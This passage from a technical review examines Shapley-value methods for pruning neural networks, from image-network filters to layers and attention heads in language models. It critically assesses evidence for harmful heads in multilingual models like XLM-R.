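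$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\left(L_{l,i}-L\right),$$

where $L_{l,i}$ is the loss after the first $i$ deletions in layer $l$, $L$ is the loss of the intact network, and $N$ is the total number of units. This is the average rise in loss over all stages of pruning, so a lower figure is better. They did the same on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
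|---|---|---|
| Count of zeros | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Sum of weight sizes | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor score | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The Shapley value reduced the average damage by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by about 40% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with the best of the other scores. This lead is much larger than the variation between runs, since the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.02 for the random and Shapley rankings. On CIFAR-10, three of the older scores did no better than random ranking, and the count of zeros did worse.

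The area includes every stage up to the removal of the whole layer, but someone who wants to delete a fifth of the filters cares only about the start of each curve. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the Shapley ranking averages over coalitions, keeps the sign of each effect, and adds an allowance for units whose effect varies between examples. The table omits leave-one-out, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from averaging over coalitions.

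In the second experiment, which is closer to practical use, Ancona and colleagues imagined an engineer who has a trained network but not its training data, and so can't retrain it to repair the damage from pruning. They pruned two networks, the VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a larger one adapted from ImageNet to recognize 200 species of birds. They computed each network's scores on 100 examples set aside from the test set. They then pruned layer by layer without retraining, removing 25% or 50% of the units for CIFAR-10 and 20% or 40% for the birds. They left the first four convolutional layers alone because these have few filters, and deleting them lowers accuracy a lot but saves little.

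The Shapley ranking gave the best accuracy in all four cases, while second place varied. Random deletion came second for light pruning on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on the birds, where the Taylor score came second. The Shapley ranking's consistency is the best argument for using it here, since an engineer without spare data can't find out which of the faster scores suits a network. Surprisingly, 100 examples were enough for the birds, even though they can cover at most half of the species.

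However, these results don't show that the deleted filters were harmful, because a ranking can outperform others just by reducing accuracy less. At the lighter pruning levels, accuracy held up well until the last four layers in the pruning sequence, then dropped quickly.

### Why untrained networks are a special case

Deleting units did improve the untrained networks described earlier, raising their accuracy on MNIST from chance to about 50% at best. This amounts to a form of training, because the procedure used the labels of 10,000 images to make 4,096 decisions to keep or delete a unit. Ancona and colleagues also say that pruning acts as optimization here. They note that earlier researchers had raised untrained networks far above chance by deleting individual weights, and this experiment shows that deleting whole units also works.

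After ordinary training, a network should have far fewer harmful units than a random network, whose weights have not been adjusted to reduce the loss. Training could have multiplied all of a unit's outgoing weights by 0.99, so once training has converged, such a change should not lower the training loss by much. A unit can still be harmful, because deleting it is a much larger change than shrinking it slightly, or because the scoring set differs from the training data.

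### How retraining hides the difference between scores

Most pruning work does retrain the network afterwards, which raises a serious objection to pruning scores in general. Researchers would delete the lowest-ranked filters, fine-tune the rest, and credit the ranking when accuracy recovered, though the fine-tuning might have been responsible. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) tested this by deleting filters at random. With 25% to 50% of the filters gone, fine-tuning brought the randomly pruned networks to the same performance as the best methods of the time. Random deletion also came close to the best methods in a test on selected ImageNet classes, and it let an object detector process 74% more frames per second with no loss of accuracy.

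Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, extended the range to 75% and found random pruning not much worse than the leading methods. They attribute the recovery to plasticity, the ability of the remaining filters to compensate for the deleted ones. They argue that if a score really picked out unimportant filters, deleting them would barely reduce accuracy, and the network would recover fully, quickly and with little data. Full recovery after long fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for a score, because networks also recover fully after random deletion.

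Ancona and colleagues accept this finding. In their networks, the gap between scores narrowed as they used more data for fine-tuning. Their experiments focus on the initial drop in accuracy, where the choice of score made a clear difference. Stier similarly concludes from the 40-neuron digit network described earlier that one can prefer much faster methods while a network still has far more parameters than it needs.

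The choice of pruning score matters when the training data are unavailable, when there are too few examples for effective fine-tuning, when retraining would take too much computation, or when pruning has used up the network's spare capacity. With plenty of data and computing time, an engineer has little reason to compute Shapley values just to make a network smaller. Fine-tuning can even correct a harmful unit without deleting it, by shrinking its outgoing weights or reversing their signs.

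### Between leave-one-out and trying every subset

Adamczewski and colleagues relate the Shapley value to two older ways of choosing what to prune. Leave-one-out uses only the largest coalition size in the Shapley formula. To delete $K$ channels, oracle pruning scores every possible set of $K$ deletions and picks the least damaging. Like the oracle, the Shapley value uses coalitions of every size, but it combines the results into one number per channel.

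This suggests a compromise, a partial Shapley value that also scores the removal of pairs and triples. However, a layer of 20 channels has 1,140 triples and a layer of 512 has about 22 million, so the method suits only small layers.

The earlier comparison with the oracle concerned the best channels to remove. Adamczewski and colleagues also asked which one to five channels are best to keep when making a very small network. The table gives the overlap with the oracle's sets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

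| Ranking | 10-channel layer | 20-channel layer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.332 |
| Partial value, up to triples | 0.584 | 0.332 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.398 |
| Sampled orders | 0.676 | 0.452 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.688 | not computed |
| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 0.600 |

In the larger layer, sampled Shapley values clearly outperform leave-one-out, which makes sense because leave-one-out never tests a network with most of its channels off. In the smaller layer, leave-one-out slightly outperforms even the exact Shapley value. Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the exact value gives the ranking closest to the oracle's, but that holds only for the channels to remove. Adding pairs and triples made the ranking worse in the smaller layer on both questions, so using more coalitions doesn't automatically help. These results come from two layers of one small network,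 and differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

They then pruned several image networks, deleting the channels with the smallest values and retraining what remained on the full training set. VGG16 on CIFAR-10 went from 15 million parameters to 3.7 million, and its error rose from 5.36% to 5.67%. A more heavily pruned version had 0.68 million parameters and an error of 7.91%. ResNet-56, a deeper image network, went from 0.86 million parameters to 0.34 million, and its error fell from 7.05% to 6.82%.

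The 0.23-point change in that last result could have come from the pruned network's extra training rather than from the removal of harmful channels, and no comparison separates the two. In the same results, a rival method from a 2022 paper on random channel pruning, which Adamczewski co-wrote, reached an error of 6.52% with 0.35 million parameters. It needed about a third more computation per image than the Shapley version, so neither was better on every measure. On ImageNet, the Shapley method removed 58.27% of the computation from the larger ResNet-50, with an error of 25.20%. Another method, ResRep, removed 54.54% with an error of 23.85%, almost exactly that of the unpruned network.

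Adamczewski and colleagues compress networks well, but their results aren't good evidence for Shapley values in particular. They report the best of three approximations for each network, which favours their method. They also retrain the networks fully, and random pruning had already done about as well as anything else in that setting. They don't test the same procedure with a random ranking in place of the Shapley one.

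### Removing whole layers from language models

The ranking matters again for language models because fully retraining them takes so much computation. They also have conveniently few large units. A model with seven billion parameters may have only 32 layers, and deleting one directly reduces the time the model takes to produce text.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, compute approximate Shapley values for these layers. They measure damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A coalition's score is the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, so 1 means no damage and anything above 1 would be an improvement. The procedure for a 32-layer model has four steps:

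1. Draw 8,000 random sets of layers to keep, divided evenly between sets of 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers.
2. Score each set on ten passages of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from BookCorpus, a collection of books.
3. Train a small surrogate network to predict these scores. Its input is a list of 32 ones and zeros for the layers that are on and off, and it has a single hidden layer of 64 neurons.
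4. Use the surrogate to predict how the score changes when each layer joins 80,000 further random sets, average the changes, and delete the layers with the lowest averages.

The surrogate predicts well within the range of sizes it was trained on. On new sets of layers of the same sizes for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it accounted for about 94% of the variance in the true scores. This fell to 25% when three of the five sizes in the test were 16, 14 and 12 layers.

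Scoring the 8,000 sets took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took about as long. Ding and colleagues compare this with at least 160 hours for scoring 80,000 sets for every layer directly. That comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage, because the 8,000 evaluations in step 2 would also be enough to sample 250 complete random orders of 32 layers, which would give unbiased Shapley values without a surrogate. The surrogate might still make better use of the same evaluations, since each one provides information about every layer, but showing this would require a test that gives both methods the same number of evaluations.

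The fixed sizes change what the average measures, as does Held and Yang's rule of stopping halfway through an order. They exclude coalitions with fewer than 18 layers, which a deployed model would never resemble. Ding and colleagues tested this choice by itself. With nine layers removed, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 24.6 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, when they used the fixed sizes. The perplexity was 60.0 when they drew sets at random without fixing their sizes, and 32.2 when they used sizes of 30, 16, 14, 12 and 10. This is better evidence than Held and Yang had that concentrating on nearly complete networks helps, although small, broken models may also be harder to predict with the surrogate.

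The main comparison covers three other methods that delete layers. SLEB removes one layer at a time and rescores the rest after each removal. Shortened-LLaMA scores each layer by how much it affects perplexity, and ShortGPT by how little the layer changes its input. Each cell below gives the perplexity on WikiText-2, then the average accuracy on nine language tasks. The intact model's average accuracy was 61.9%.

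| Method | 3 layers removed | 6 removed | 9 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 14.7; 57.8% | 18.9; 52.3% | 24.6; 46.9% | 38.1; 39.5% |
| SLEB | 14.2; 56.4% | 19.5; 51.4% | 27.5; 45.4% | 58.1; 38.1% |
| Shortened-LLaMA | 16.7; 58.2% | 36.4; 50.5% | 82.0; 45.1% | 304.5; 36.4% |
| ShortGPT | 16.7; 57.1% | 36.4; 50.5% | 82.0; 45.1% | 158.0; 39.1% |

The Shapley ranking's advantage in perplexity grows with the number of deletions, as expected if interactions between layers matter more when many are gone. With twelve deletions, Shortened-LLaMA removed layers 18 to 29 and ShortGPT removed layers 19 to 30, each a single unbroken block, while the Shapley ranking spread its deletions between layers 8 and 27. This may explain why the other methods did worse, since each layer in those blocks was probably easy to spare only while its neighbours were there to compensate.

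The gains in accuracy are much smaller, at most about 1.5 percentage points over the best competing method, and with three layers removed the Shapley method is slightly behind. With twelve layers removed, the models being compared are badly damaged. The Shapley-pruned model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

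SLEB also compares better with the Shapley method than the last column suggests. With twelve layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, SLEB had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 126.9, against 304.5 for the Shapley method, though the Shapley method did better on two other text datasets. SLEB rescores the layers after every deletion, which also accounts for interactions between them without needing Shapley values.

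Rescoring can also miss the best layers to remove. In one example from Ding and colleagues, layer 27 was the least important single layer, and rescoring after its removal selected layer 10 next. The best pair to remove was 10 and 11, but the difference was small, with a perplexity of 15.43 compared with 15.45 for 27 and 10.

They also tried light retraining with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This lowered perplexity for every method, and with twelve layers removed, their selection still had the lowest perplexity. Light retraining evidently doesn't erase the effect of a poor choice of layers the way full fine-tuning did for the image networks.

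These experiments give no evidence of a harmful layer. After the first three deletions from LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy was lower on all nine tasks. The method would also have trouble finding a harmful layer, because the surrogate's output always lies between 0 and 1, and a pruned model that beats the original would need a score above 1. The surrogate could still produce a negative average for a layer that makes models that have already been pruned worse, but the ranking identifies the layers that the model can most easily do without.

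### Scores that cannot detect harm

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ranks attention heads by a quantity that can never be negative. It is the pairwise version of the Shapley value mentioned earlier, applied to the entropy of the positions that heads attend to:

$$\phi_i=H_i+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(i;j).$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$ over the 500 mathematics problems, and $I(i;j)$, the mutual information, measures how much information the choices of heads $i$ and $j$ share. Neither can be negative. The full Shapley values can't be negative either, because adding a head to a group never lowers the group's joint entropy. A low value means a head's behaviour varies little or has little in common with that of other heads, not that the head causes errors.

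The plus sign in front of the sum also looks like a mistake. Bouchaffra's general formula for the dividend of a group gives $H_{ij}-H_i-H_j$ for a pair, where $H_{ij}$ is the joint entropy, and this equals minus the mutual information. The published rule gives extra credit to two heads that duplicate each other, which tends to protect them from pruning, whereas a minus sign would reduce their credit.

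Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, had an estimated mutual information of 6.215. Bouchaffra reads this as a sign of high redundancy, but it probably reflects the size of the sample. The figure is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems, and no estimate from 500 examples can exceed it. Any two heads reach that maximum if each produces a different pattern of positions on every problem, even if the heads are unrelated.

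The ranking still had some practical value. When Bouchaffra used it to remove 20% of the heads in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the model processed 22% more tokens per second and its perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. The increase may have been smaller because a head with low entropy attends to much the same positions whatever the input, so the model loses little information without it. At pruning levels below about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. Pruning by the ranking raised perplexity at every level, which again suggests that the removed heads were dispensable rather than harmful.

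### Experts and uneven pruning

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to decide how much to thin each layer of a language model, an approach called non-uniform pruning. According to Ding and colleagues, the method saves computation by considering only the influence of adjacent layers. It thins layers with low values but does not remove them, so even if a layer had a negative value, someone would have to delete the whole layer to test whether the network works better without it.

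*SHAPE* (2026) concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks (experts) and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Experts are well suited to coalition-based pruning because removing one sends its tokens to others, so the damage depends on which experts remain. An expert could in principle be harmful, for instance if the router sends it tokens that another expert would handle better. Compressing a model to a fixed size can't show whether any experts are harmful, because the target forces deletions whether or not they help. The direct test is to delete only the experts with negative Shapley values, without retraining, and check whether the score rises on examples not used in the ranking.

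## Attention heads that hurt performance in some languages

Held and Yang took a multilingual language model, deleted the attention heads with negative Shapley values, left all the other weights unchanged, and measured accuracy on separate examples. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages on one task and in 6 of 13 on another. This is good evidence that a trained model can contain harmful heads and that Shapley values can find them. It is weaker evidence for their proposed explanation, that heads specialized to some languages hurt performance in others.

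### Why languages interfere with one another

Training one model on many languages usually helps the languages with little text, because the model can reuse patterns learned from the others. But in a model of fixed size, adding languages past some point lowers performance, an effect called interference. The common explanation is that the languages share the same weights, so each new language leaves less capacity for the rest. The usual remedy is to add weights, either throughout the model or in modules reserved for particular languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites several designs in which reserved modules reduced interference.

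Held and Yang doubted that limited capacity was the whole problem, because other researchers had pruned pretrained language models heavily with little loss in performance. They suggested that some parts of a model specialize in patterns found in only some languages and add noise when the model processes other languages.

Earlier experiments support both explanations. In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) trained small models on either one language or English plus one other language. The single-language models did better in every language except Swahili, which had the least text. Early in the training of the two-language models, weight changes that reduced the error on one language tended to increase it on the other. Wang and colleagues also learned a separate pruning mask for each language in a model trained on Arabic and English. The masks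 differed, and some of the weights least needed for Arabic were needed for English. This comes close to Held and Yang's hypothesis, but the mask training penalized every weight kept, so a weight pruned for Arabic may have been useless for that language rather than harmful.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) supports the capacity explanation, since interference depended on the size of the model relative to its data. A model trained on 15.2 million English–Spanish examples behaved much like one a quarter of its size trained on 3.8 million. *ATLAS* (2025) fitted a formula to the losses of many multilingual models and found only a mild capacity effect, partly offset by transfer between languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to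 represent languages well grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the proof concerns the geometry of the model's internal representations, and real models in the same paper still got worse as languages were added.

Measuring the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied converting informal spelling into standard spelling. Performance fell by about 40% with 12 languages, and by about 52% when the total amount of training text stayed fixed. The experiment rules out a shortage of data as the cause, but the cause could still be a shortage of weights or clashes between languages.

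Deleting heads from a trained model can help show whether it performs poorly in some languages because it lacks capacity or because some heads add noise. Accuracy should rise if some heads add noise, but not if the model lacks only capacity, since deleting heads would leave it with even less. Both explanations can be true, because a larger model might have had room for a separate head where a smaller one has to use the same head for every language.

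### Deleting the negative heads

Held and Yang used the English-tuned model described earlier, XLM-R Base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. People often fine-tune multilingual models on English alone when they have no labelled examples in the target language. For each language, Held and Yang computed the Shapley values on 512 development examples, deleted the heads that their confidence rule marked as negative, and measured accuracy on the test set. The version published in 2023 stops sampling a head once its confidence interval lies entirely above or below zero, so unlucky samples can now lead it to delete a useful head as well as keep a harmful one.

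They compared this with two other ways of choosing the same number of heads to delete. One picked heads at random, with results averaged over ten draws. The other picked the heads with the lowest unsigned gradient scores, a measure Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed in 2019. The table gives test accuracy on XNLI, a language inference task, for six of the languages and for the average.

| Language | Heads deleted | Unpruned | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
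|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Greek | 4 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| Hindi | 7 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Thai | 7 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Mean of all 15 | 5.7 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.37 for Swahili to 3.78 for Chinese. The gains were statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages, all except Greek, Spanish and Swahili. Deleting random heads lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. These results are stronger evidence of harmful units than the compression experiments gave, because accuracy rose above that of the unpruned model.

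The gradient score matched the Shapley ranking for Hindi and for Chinese, where the gain was largest. Deleting the nine heads with the lowest gradient scores raised Chinese accuracy by 3.7 points, so at least some of those heads must have been harmful. Held and Yang conclude that the score mostly finds heads with little effect, which fits its mean gain of 0.4 points but understates how well it did in these two languages. To save computation, they suggest using gradients to shortlist the heads that affect the output most, then using Shapley values to find the direction of the effect. On Chinese, such a shortlist would have left out heads whose removal helps.

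The method also needs 512 labelled examples in each target language, even though the model is trained only on English. Held and Yang describe this as a very efficient form of learning, since each language's version can be stored as 144 on/off settings. However, they do not compare pruning with training the model on the same 512 examples. The experiment therefore shows that the examples can be useful for pruning, but not that pruning is the best use of them.

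### Part-of-speech tagging and the gain from random deletion

The other task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Seven of the 13 languages, including English, had no heads with negative values, so nothing changed for them. The other six improved:

| Language | Heads deleted | Unpruned | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
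| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The average gain for these six languages was 3.4 points, but Chinese accounts for most of it. Without Chinese, the average is 1.6 points, about the same as on XNLI. Accuracy on Chinese rose by 12.4 points from 50.2%, and the "24.7%" improvement that Held and Yang report is relative to that starting accuracy.

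Deleting 18 random heads also raised Chinese accuracy, by 5.1 points. That is 41% of the 12.4-point gain from deleting heads by Shapley ranking, so the ranking accounts for the other 7.3 points. Held and Yang write that random pruning was ineffectual or harmful on both tasks, but they mark this improvement as statistically significant in their results.

In Chinese tagging, each of the 18 random deletions added about 0.3 points on average, so the average head must do some harm in the nearly complete network. A few specialized heads therefore seem unlikely to cause all the harm. One possibility is that during fine-tuning on English, the model learned to rely on cues that mislead it in Chinese, so weakening almost any part of the attention mechanism helps. The heads picked by the ranking were still much more harmful than those picked at random, but the evidence for a small set of noisy, language-specific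 heads is weaker for Chinese tagging than the size of the gain suggests.

For the seven languages without negative heads, Held and Yang suspect that the interference lies in the feed-forward layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow each attention layer. Experiments by Wang and colleagues partly support this. On a task of finding names in text, sharing a model with English lowered the other six languages' scores by 2.2 points on average. Giving each language its own feed-forward layers recovered 1.8 of those points, whereas separate attention layers recovered only 0.1. On tagging, where the loss was 3.0 points, separate feed-forward layers recovered 2.1 and separate attention layers 1.2. The feed-forward layers had about twice as many weights as the attention layers, which may account for part of the difference.

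Separate layers can badly hurt transfer between languages, though. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English and tested them on the other languages, separate feed-forward layers lowered the average score for finding names from 57.4 to 13.8. Deleting heads after fine-tuning avoids this problem because all the languages still share the remaining weights. Another approach is to keep one set of weights but train each language using its own part of them. In *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022), the two best models of this kind also had the fewest conflicts between languages during training.

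### Are the harmful heads specific to a language?

The attention heads' Shapley values on XNLI agreed closely across languages, except in Swahili. The fifth head in layer six had a positive value only in Swahili and was among the two most negative heads in each of the other 14 languages. This makes it the best example of what Held and Yang were looking for, a head that hurts performance in some languages but not others.

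This is still only one head, and the data don't establish that it is specific to Swahili. XLM-R was trained on about 100 languages, and the head might help any of the 85 or so that the experiment left out. Its position in layer six, in the middle of the model, is also a little surprising. According to work cited in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), language-specific processing tends to happen in early and late layers, while the middle layers do work common to all languages. That pattern comes mainly from newer and larger models, however, so it may not apply to XLM-R.

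Held and Yang also tested whether the values transfer across languages. They deleted the four heads with negative values for English and ran the same pruned model on all 15 languages. The table compares these results with those from pruning each language using its own values.

| Ranking | Mean change, own-language values | Mean change, English values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +1.59 | +1.59 |
| Gradient | +0.44 | +0.36 |
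| Random | −3.49 | −3.77 |

The mean gain was the same for the Shapley ranking. German and Urdu did better with the English values, five languages did worse, and the other eight had identical accuracy to one decimal place. The identical figures are surprising because, in six of those eight, the language's own ranking had deleted one to three more heads than the English ranking. The extra deletions may have made no difference, or one of the tables may contain an error.

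This is useful in practice because English labels are easy to get. But choosing heads separately for each language brought no average benefit on XNLI, which is evidence against the language-specific explanation there. The heads that did the most damage in English also hurt performance in languages as different as Thai and Arabic. They look more like general faults in the fine-tuned model than parts that only some languages need.

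Attention heads can also hurt performance in a model trained on only one language. Held and Yang cite a 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues, which found that switching off heads sometimes improved the English version of BERT. A fair test of interference between languages would apply the same procedure to an English-only model of similar size. If deleting negative heads also raised that model's accuracy by a point, there would be little reason to attribute XLM-R's one-point gain in English to the removal of interference from other languages.

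The tagging results fit the language-specific explanation better. English had no negative heads on this task, so there were no English deletions to apply to other languages. Yet six other languages, including Chinese and Urdu, improved when their own negative heads were removed. However, the tagging sentences weren't translations of each other, as the XNLI sentences were, so some of the differences between languages could come from the sentences' subject matter or how people annotated them.

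### Deleting more heads

Held and Yang removed attention heads one by one in the order of their Shapley ranking, and accuracy on XNLI stayed above the unpruned model's for the first six removals. They found no strongly harmful heads with any other ranking, not even the one from plain Shapley sampling.

The gains may not be due to the Shapley value as such, because truncation makes the version that worked closer to the leave-one-out effect than the textbook value is. Held and Yang didn't compare against leave-one-out. It would have been an easy baseline to add, since it needs only 145 evaluations per language, and it might have found many of the same heads.

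The Shapley ranking's lead over the gradient score peaked at 12.2 points, with 44% of the model's capacity left, but averaged only 0.6 points over all levels of pruning. The large lead must therefore have been confined to a fairly narrow range, with the two rankings close together or the gradient score ahead over much of the rest. The gradient score was better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, although by then neither ranking kept accuracy much above chance. The Shapley ranking did best when few heads had been removed, which is the range that matters for deleting a handful of harmful heads. For compression, its average advantage is too small to justify several days of computation.

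### What the heads attend to

To explain why some heads help or harm performance, Held and Yang looked at which words the heads attend to. They first took the 20 highest-valued heads for each language and kept the four that appeared in every list. The highest-ranked of these, the ninth head in layer two, linked words in the first sentence to near-synonyms in the second. This plausibly helps, since judging whether one sentence follows from another depends on matching words with similar meanings in any language.

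The 2022 preprint makes the same claim about a different head. In that version, only two heads appeared in every list, and the one linking synonyms was the eighth head in layer four. Both versions report the same accuracy figures, and neither explains the change. Several heads may well match synonyms, but the discrepancy shows how easy it is to find a convincing pattern in any head one examines.

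The evidence about the fifth head in layer six is less clear. In one Swahili example, the head links the endings of "Mimi Huishi" and "Ninaishi", two ways of saying "I live". The preprint presents this as behaviour unique to Swahili. The published version adds that the model split these words incorrectly and that the pattern was rare in the Swahili examples.

Held and Yang therefore looked for a difference across the whole dataset. They counted the inputs in which every token attended mainly to separator tokens, which mark where each sentence begins or ends. Earlier research had suggested that heads do this when the pattern they detect is absent. It happened in 56% of the Swahili inputs. The average for the other languages was 41%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which puts Swahili about 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

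But if attending to separators means that a head is inactive, this one is inactive more often in Swahili than in other languages, which is odd for a head that supposedly specializes in Swahili. A simpler explanation is that the head does less harm in Swahili because it is less active there. Held and Yang instead suggest that it supports a rare Swahili pattern, possibly the result of poor word splitting, and adds noise in other languages. They note that removing it had little effect on Swahili. Deleting the English set of harmful heads, which included this one, lowered Swahili accuracy from 63.4% to 63.3%.

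They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention patterns are a sound way to explain a model's behaviour. Switching off only this head and measuring test accuracy in each of the 15 languages would have been more informative than the patterns and taken very little computation.

### Multilingual language models since 2025

No replication of the negative-head result appears to have been published, either for XLM-R or for the larger text-generating decoder models that have since become standard, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest later studies examine heads in such models one language at a time, but they don't test a model after removing the heads with negative Shapley values.

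Naufil (2026), *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, comes closest to testing whether some heads hurt performance in particular languages. He switched off each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of Aya-23-8B, a model for 23 languages, one at a time. Each time, the model answered the same 500 questions in English and Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Switching off some heads changed accuracy in only one of the languages, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. However, Naufil doesn't explain how large a change had to be to count, and a single changed answer moves accuracy by 0.2 points. With 768 comparisons (384 heads in two languages), many heads could look specific to a language by chance.

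One of his examples shows why a corrected answer is weak evidence that the head switched off was harmful. The model wrongly answered "the League of Nations" to a question about a treaty. Switching off any one of five different heads, spread over four layers, changed this to the correct "Treaty of Lausanne". The model was probably close to undecided between the two answers, so that many small disturbances could tip it either way, though all five heads may have been misleading it. In another example, switching off any one of eight heads changed a correct answer to the same wrong one.

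Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored the heads of Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with a single forward and backward pass over text in each language:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|m_i\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_i}\right|\cdot\mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_i}<0\right)\right],$$

where $m_i$ is a gate on head $i$ and $L$ is the loss. The last factor is 1 when opening the gate slightly further would lower the loss, and 0 otherwise. The score thus counts only the examples on which a head helps, so a harmful head and an irrelevant one both score close to zero. Reversing the inequality would give a fast score for harm, but Liu and colleagues don't try this.

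They nevertheless found a case in which heads important for one language cause errors in others. Mistral-7B often summarized foreign-language articles in English. Switching off between 1% and 5% of the heads, chosen for their importance to English, raised the share of articles summarized in their own language to 100%, from 35% for Vietnamese, 67% for Spanish and 78% for Thai. Summary quality generally rose too, although much of this is probably because the quality measure compares each summary with one written in the right language.

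This supports the idea that parts specialized to one language can interfere with others, and it does so in a much larger model than XLM-R. The harm is different, however, because the model could summarize the articles but wrote the summaries in the wrong language. The test used only 100 articles per language and included no comparison with random heads.

Such a comparison would have been useful, because deleting heads at random sometimes helps these models too. In another of their experiments, switching off about 5% of Llama-3.2-3B's heads at random raised its average summary score from 66.3 to 66.8, and its Vietnamese score from 71.4 to 75.5. As with Chinese tagging in XLM-R, a gain after deleting selected heads means little unless we know the effect of deleting random ones.

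Liu and colleagues also trained gates on the 14 to 20 most important heads for each language, using 200 examples. Accuracy on a question-answering test rose by about 5 points on average, compared with about 1 point for gates on random heads. This suggests that adjusting a few heads can be more useful than deleting them when labelled examples are available. The gain doesn't show that any of the heads were harmful, since a gate can amplify a head as well as weaken it.

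### Finding interfering heads without Shapley values

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, look for harmful heads by training the gates of all the heads together. Each gate $G_{\ell,h}$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The model's own weights stay fixed while the gates change to minimize

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

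where $\sigma^{-1}$ is an increasing function of the gate, clipped so that it can't dominate. The first sum measures how badly the gated model predicts the correct text $y$ from the prompt $x$. The second nudges the gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and closed when it is negative.

The procedure first fits the gates with $\lambda=0$, then refits them twice from that starting point, once with the sign of $\lambda$ that nudges gates open and once with the sign that nudges them closed. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open despite the nudge to close, "interfering" if its gate stays closed despite the nudge to open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the nudge both times. The procedure takes minutes even for models with billions of weights.

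The procedure searches for one combination of gates that works well and evaluates each head within that combination, whereas the Shapley value averages a head's effect over many coalitions. This avoids penalizing a head for what it does in badly damaged networks, but the head's label depends on which combination the search finds.

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights on syntax, common-sense and mathematics questions. As they switched off the heads labelled interfering, the models assigned more probability to the correct text, as expected from the label. But when they repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, the labels changed a lot. The ranges below cover the four models.

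| Task | Heads interfering in at least one run | Heads interfering in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 51.3–59.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Common sense | 22.2–55.7% | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 13.8–47.2% | 0.1–1.3% |

For the smallest model on syntax, 57.2% of heads were labelled "interfering" in at least one run and 0.2% in every run. If every head had an 8% chance of getting the label in each run, about 57% would get it at least once and practically none would get it every time. So apart from a few consistent heads, the results look much as they would if "interfering" weren't a lasting property of particular heads. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping groups of heads that can each do the task, and that whether a head helps or harms depends on which others are active.

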